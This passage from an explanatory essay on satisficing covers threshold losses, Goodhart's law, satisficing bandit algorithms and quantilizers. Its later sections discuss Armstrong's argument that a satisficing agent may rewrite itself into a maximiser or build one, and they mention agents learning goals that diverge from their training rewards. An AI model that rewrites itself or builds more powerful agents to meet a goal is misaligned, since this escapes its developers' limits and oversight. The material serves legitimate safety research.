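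This can be an advantage. Ramirez and colleagues fitted polynomials to noisy points from a cosine wave. With high-degree polynomials, ordinary training overfitted the noise, while Feasible Learning gave smoother curves when its bound equalled one standard deviation of the noise. The overfitted curves also met the bounds, so the constraints alone did not produce the smoothness. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that it also depended on the solver, and that the bounds prevent overfitting only if the optimiser doesn't tend to push the losses below them.

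A defender of indifference can reply that it leaves room for other criteria. In the insect example, adding a small penalty on b² moves the weights from (0.1, 0.3) to (1, 0) while leaving the hinge loss at zero. Simon discusses choices with several goals, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, each of which can have its own minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mixed approach in machine learning that maximises one measure, such as accuracy, and sets acceptable levels for others, such as the false positive rate and running time.

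The reply works only if the developer knows what to add. They have to notice that the model relies on leaves before they can penalise that weight. A general-purpose criterion such as weight decay may not help. Here it favours the shortest acceptable weight vector, (0.1, 0.3), which gradient descent found without it. Indifference between acceptable solutions is therefore useful when the developer has another criterion to apply, but risky when the optimiser determines the solution without anyone noticing.

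### When training stops but the system doesn't

A zero gradient stops a model's weights from changing but doesn't limit what the model does afterwards. An image classifier trained with the hinge loss carries out the same calculation on every new photograph, whatever its training margins were. The difference between stopping weight updates and limiting behavior matters more for a system that takes actions. Metoyer's capped reward limited how much reward an agent could get in an episode, yet many agents kept acting almost at random instead of finishing the task.

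A model can also learn satisficing behaviour from a loss that never goes flat. For example, a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy could learn to imitate people who accept the first adequate offer.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a more general argument against reading a model's behaviour off its objective. They use the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that training produces a model that truly optimises its stated objective. To show that this belief is false in practice, they divide the gap between the trained model's expected loss on new data and the lowest possible expected loss into three parts:

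- Approximation error arises because even the best setting of the model's weights may not match the ideal function.
- Estimation error arises because training uses a limited sample instead of all the cases the model will meet.
- Optimisation error arises because training may not find the weights with the lowest training loss.

Optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues say that none of the three errors can be. In Wu and colleagues' work on noisy labels, a model trained with early stopping had a lower expected loss on new data than one trained to the limit. Failing to minimise the training loss therefore brought the model closer to the real aim. The main conclusion still holds, because the total gap can't be negative and is almost never exactly zero.

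A threshold can let training reach the lowest possible training loss. The hinge loss, for example, can fall to exactly zero on separable data. Reaching that minimum does not determine what the model will do on new examples.

Missing an exact optimum is also a weak sense of failure. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time fails in this sense but may still be useful. Models that learn the wrong pattern are stronger evidence. Maier and colleagues cite a vision model that associated insects with leafy backgrounds and could fail when the background changed, much like the linear model above. An agent could likewise learn a goal that matches its training rewards but differs from them in new situations, so a threshold in the reward wouldn't guarantee a threshold in the goal.

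They still propose limiting optimisation. They argue that developers can't write down exactly what they want, and that strongly optimising an imperfect measure can eventually make the real outcome worse, an effect known as Goodhart's law. They also argue that nobody can locate the point where this begins in advance. This supports having some threshold but makes choosing one harder, because a threshold set beyond that point would allow the damage before training stopped.

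### Satisficing bandits

Bandit problems, named after slot machines, offer a case where the standard applies directly to behaviour. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. It doesn't know the arms' average rewards at the start. Ordinary regret adds up the difference between the best arm's average reward and the average reward of each arm the learner chooses. Satisficing regret instead adds up

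max(0, S − r),

where S is the standard and r is the chosen arm's average reward. This is a hinge with its threshold at S.

Suppose three arms have average rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the standard is 0.7. A learner that chooses the second arm 10,000 times has an ordinary regret of 1,000, because each choice earns 0.1 less on average than the best arm would. Its satisficing regret is zero, because the second arm meets the standard.

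The change of measure allows a much stronger guarantee. With ordinary regret, even a good learner's losses keep growing, typically with the logarithm of the number of choices it has made, because it must keep checking for a better arm. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) showed that regret can stay bounded if it's enough to find an arm that meets the standard with a chosen level of confidence. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, gave an algorithm whose expected satisficing regret stays below a constant if an acceptable arm exists. If none exists, its ordinary regret still grows only logarithmically.

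The constant in such results usually depends on how far the best unacceptable arm falls below the standard. In the example, this gap is 0.1. If the arms are prices that can take any value, some may fall short by an arbitrarily small amount, and the bound becomes useless. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, replaced it with a bound based on how far the best arm exceeds the standard, which is 0.2 here. Their algorithm, SELECT, works in rounds:

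- It runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for a while and picks a candidate at random from the arms that algorithm chose.
- It tries the candidate a fixed number of times to collect data.
- It keeps choosing the candidate as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward, the lower end of a confidence interval, stays above the standard. If the estimate falls below, a new round begins.

SELECT can stop searching, but it must keep testing the arm it chose. If a learner instead explored once and then committed to an arm for good, with a 1% chance of choosing one that falls short by 0.1, its expected regret would grow by 0.001 per choice and reach 1,000 after a million choices. The hinge loss also keeps checking each example during training, so one that falls back below its threshold affects the weights again.

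This learner does better on the four tests than any of the training losses. Satisficing regret treats all acceptable arms equally, the search can end, and the standard applies to the reward itself. The behaviour is satisficing because the stopping rule is written into the algorithm and doesn't have to be learned in training. The reward may still not measure what people want.

Satisficing can become the same as maximising if the standard is high enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) describes a standard set halfway between the best and second-best arms, at 0.85 in the example, so that only the best arm is acceptable. A high standard is also harder to meet. Feng and colleagues proved a lower bound on satisficing regret that is proportional to the number of arms divided by the gap between the best arm and the standard, so halving the gap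 doubles the bound.

A standard that no arm can meet can prevent the search from ending. Shinriki and colleagues studied a rule that subtracts the standard from each arm's observed average, then multiplies the result by that arm's share of past choices. Suppose two arms both average 0.6, the standard is 0.8, and the learner has chosen the first arm 90% of the time. Their values are −0.18 and −0.02, so the learner tries the second, which has the higher value. As the second arm's share grows, its value falls, and the learner keeps switching between the two. In simulations, adjusting the standard to the evidence reduced ordinary regret, which fits Simon's idea that aspirations fall after failure.

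Rewards can also change over time. If the times of these changes were known, the learner could restart at each one, and its total satisficing regret would grow only with the number of changes. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) examines the harder case in which the times are unknown. An arm that was good enough may stop being so, and a learner that has stopped exploring has little information about the alternatives.

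Feng and Ma (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, add resource limits. A satisficing policy must meet the reward standard and stay within its expected budget over the whole run. When such a policy exists, their method keeps expected satisficing regret constant. The budget matters because a reward standard alone doesn't limit how much of its resources the learner uses to meet it.

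### Could a satisficing agent choose extreme means?

A bandit learner can only choose arms, but an agent that can rewrite its own program or build other agents has more ways to meet a standard, and some may be dangerous. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content once its expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes, reaches a set level. He argues that such an agent can easily reach that level by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so putting one in charge gives an expected utility at least as high as the satisficer would achieve itself.

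A commenter called BruceyB gives an example in which a satisficer can meet its standard only by becoming a maximiser. An agent with a standard of 9 paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its standard. If it becomes a maximiser before the toss, it will refuse the 9, so it expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets its standard.

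The example depends on the standard being just out of reach. With a standard of 8.5, the agent could stay as it was. Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, and sometimes has to, but not that it always will. His conclusion that satisficers are about as likely to be dangerous as maximisers also assumes that rewriting itself is usually the easiest way for an agent to succeed, which he thinks would be true for a self-improving agent with a complicated task. Another commenter replies that an agent able to choose a whole plan in advance could follow the maximiser's plan without rewriting itself. The agent would still behave as a maximiser does.

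Some critics blame Armstrong's definition. His agent applies its limit to the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a gamble with a 10^(−100) chance of producing 10^101 paperclips, since the expected number is 10. If the limit applied to the number in each outcome before averaging, the same gamble would be worth almost nothing, and the agent would prefer a reliable way to make 9. Flooding and iFlood differ in a similar way, as flooding applies its threshold to the average loss and iFlood applies it to the loss on each example.

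Armstrong answers that an agent with a limit inside each outcome is a maximiser with bounded utility. It might count its paperclips obsessively to become a little more certain that it had enough. An agent of either kind might also build a powerful maximiser to do the work for it. Part of the problem is that the standard rates a modest plan and an extreme one equally if both meet it.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as a way to favour ordinary plans. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains that a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, for example weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q, such as the top 10%.

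A quantilizer limits the expected harm from actions that the utility function wrongly favours. Restricting the choice to the top share q can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q, so expected harm rises by at most the same factor. If people would take some disastrous action once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in 10,000. This limit also partly answers Armstrong. A quantilizer will rarely build a maximiser if people would almost never do so, even though building one may be a good way to meet a standard.

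The protection depends on the starting distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because each choice can raise an action's probability by a factor of up to 1/q, and these factors multiply. Over ten choices with q = 0.1, the probability of a particular sequence of actions can rise by a factor of up to 10^10. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

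None of this makes gradient descent on a hinge loss unstable, because the update rule only changes weights and doesn't compare plans or consider replacing itself. Armstrong's argument becomes relevant if the trained system can plan and has a standard of its own. A threshold loss also doesn't give such a system a quantilizer's protection. A quantilizer draws its action from a distribution that someone chose for its ordinary actions, while gradient descent follows a path from the starting weights to the first acceptable model it reaches.
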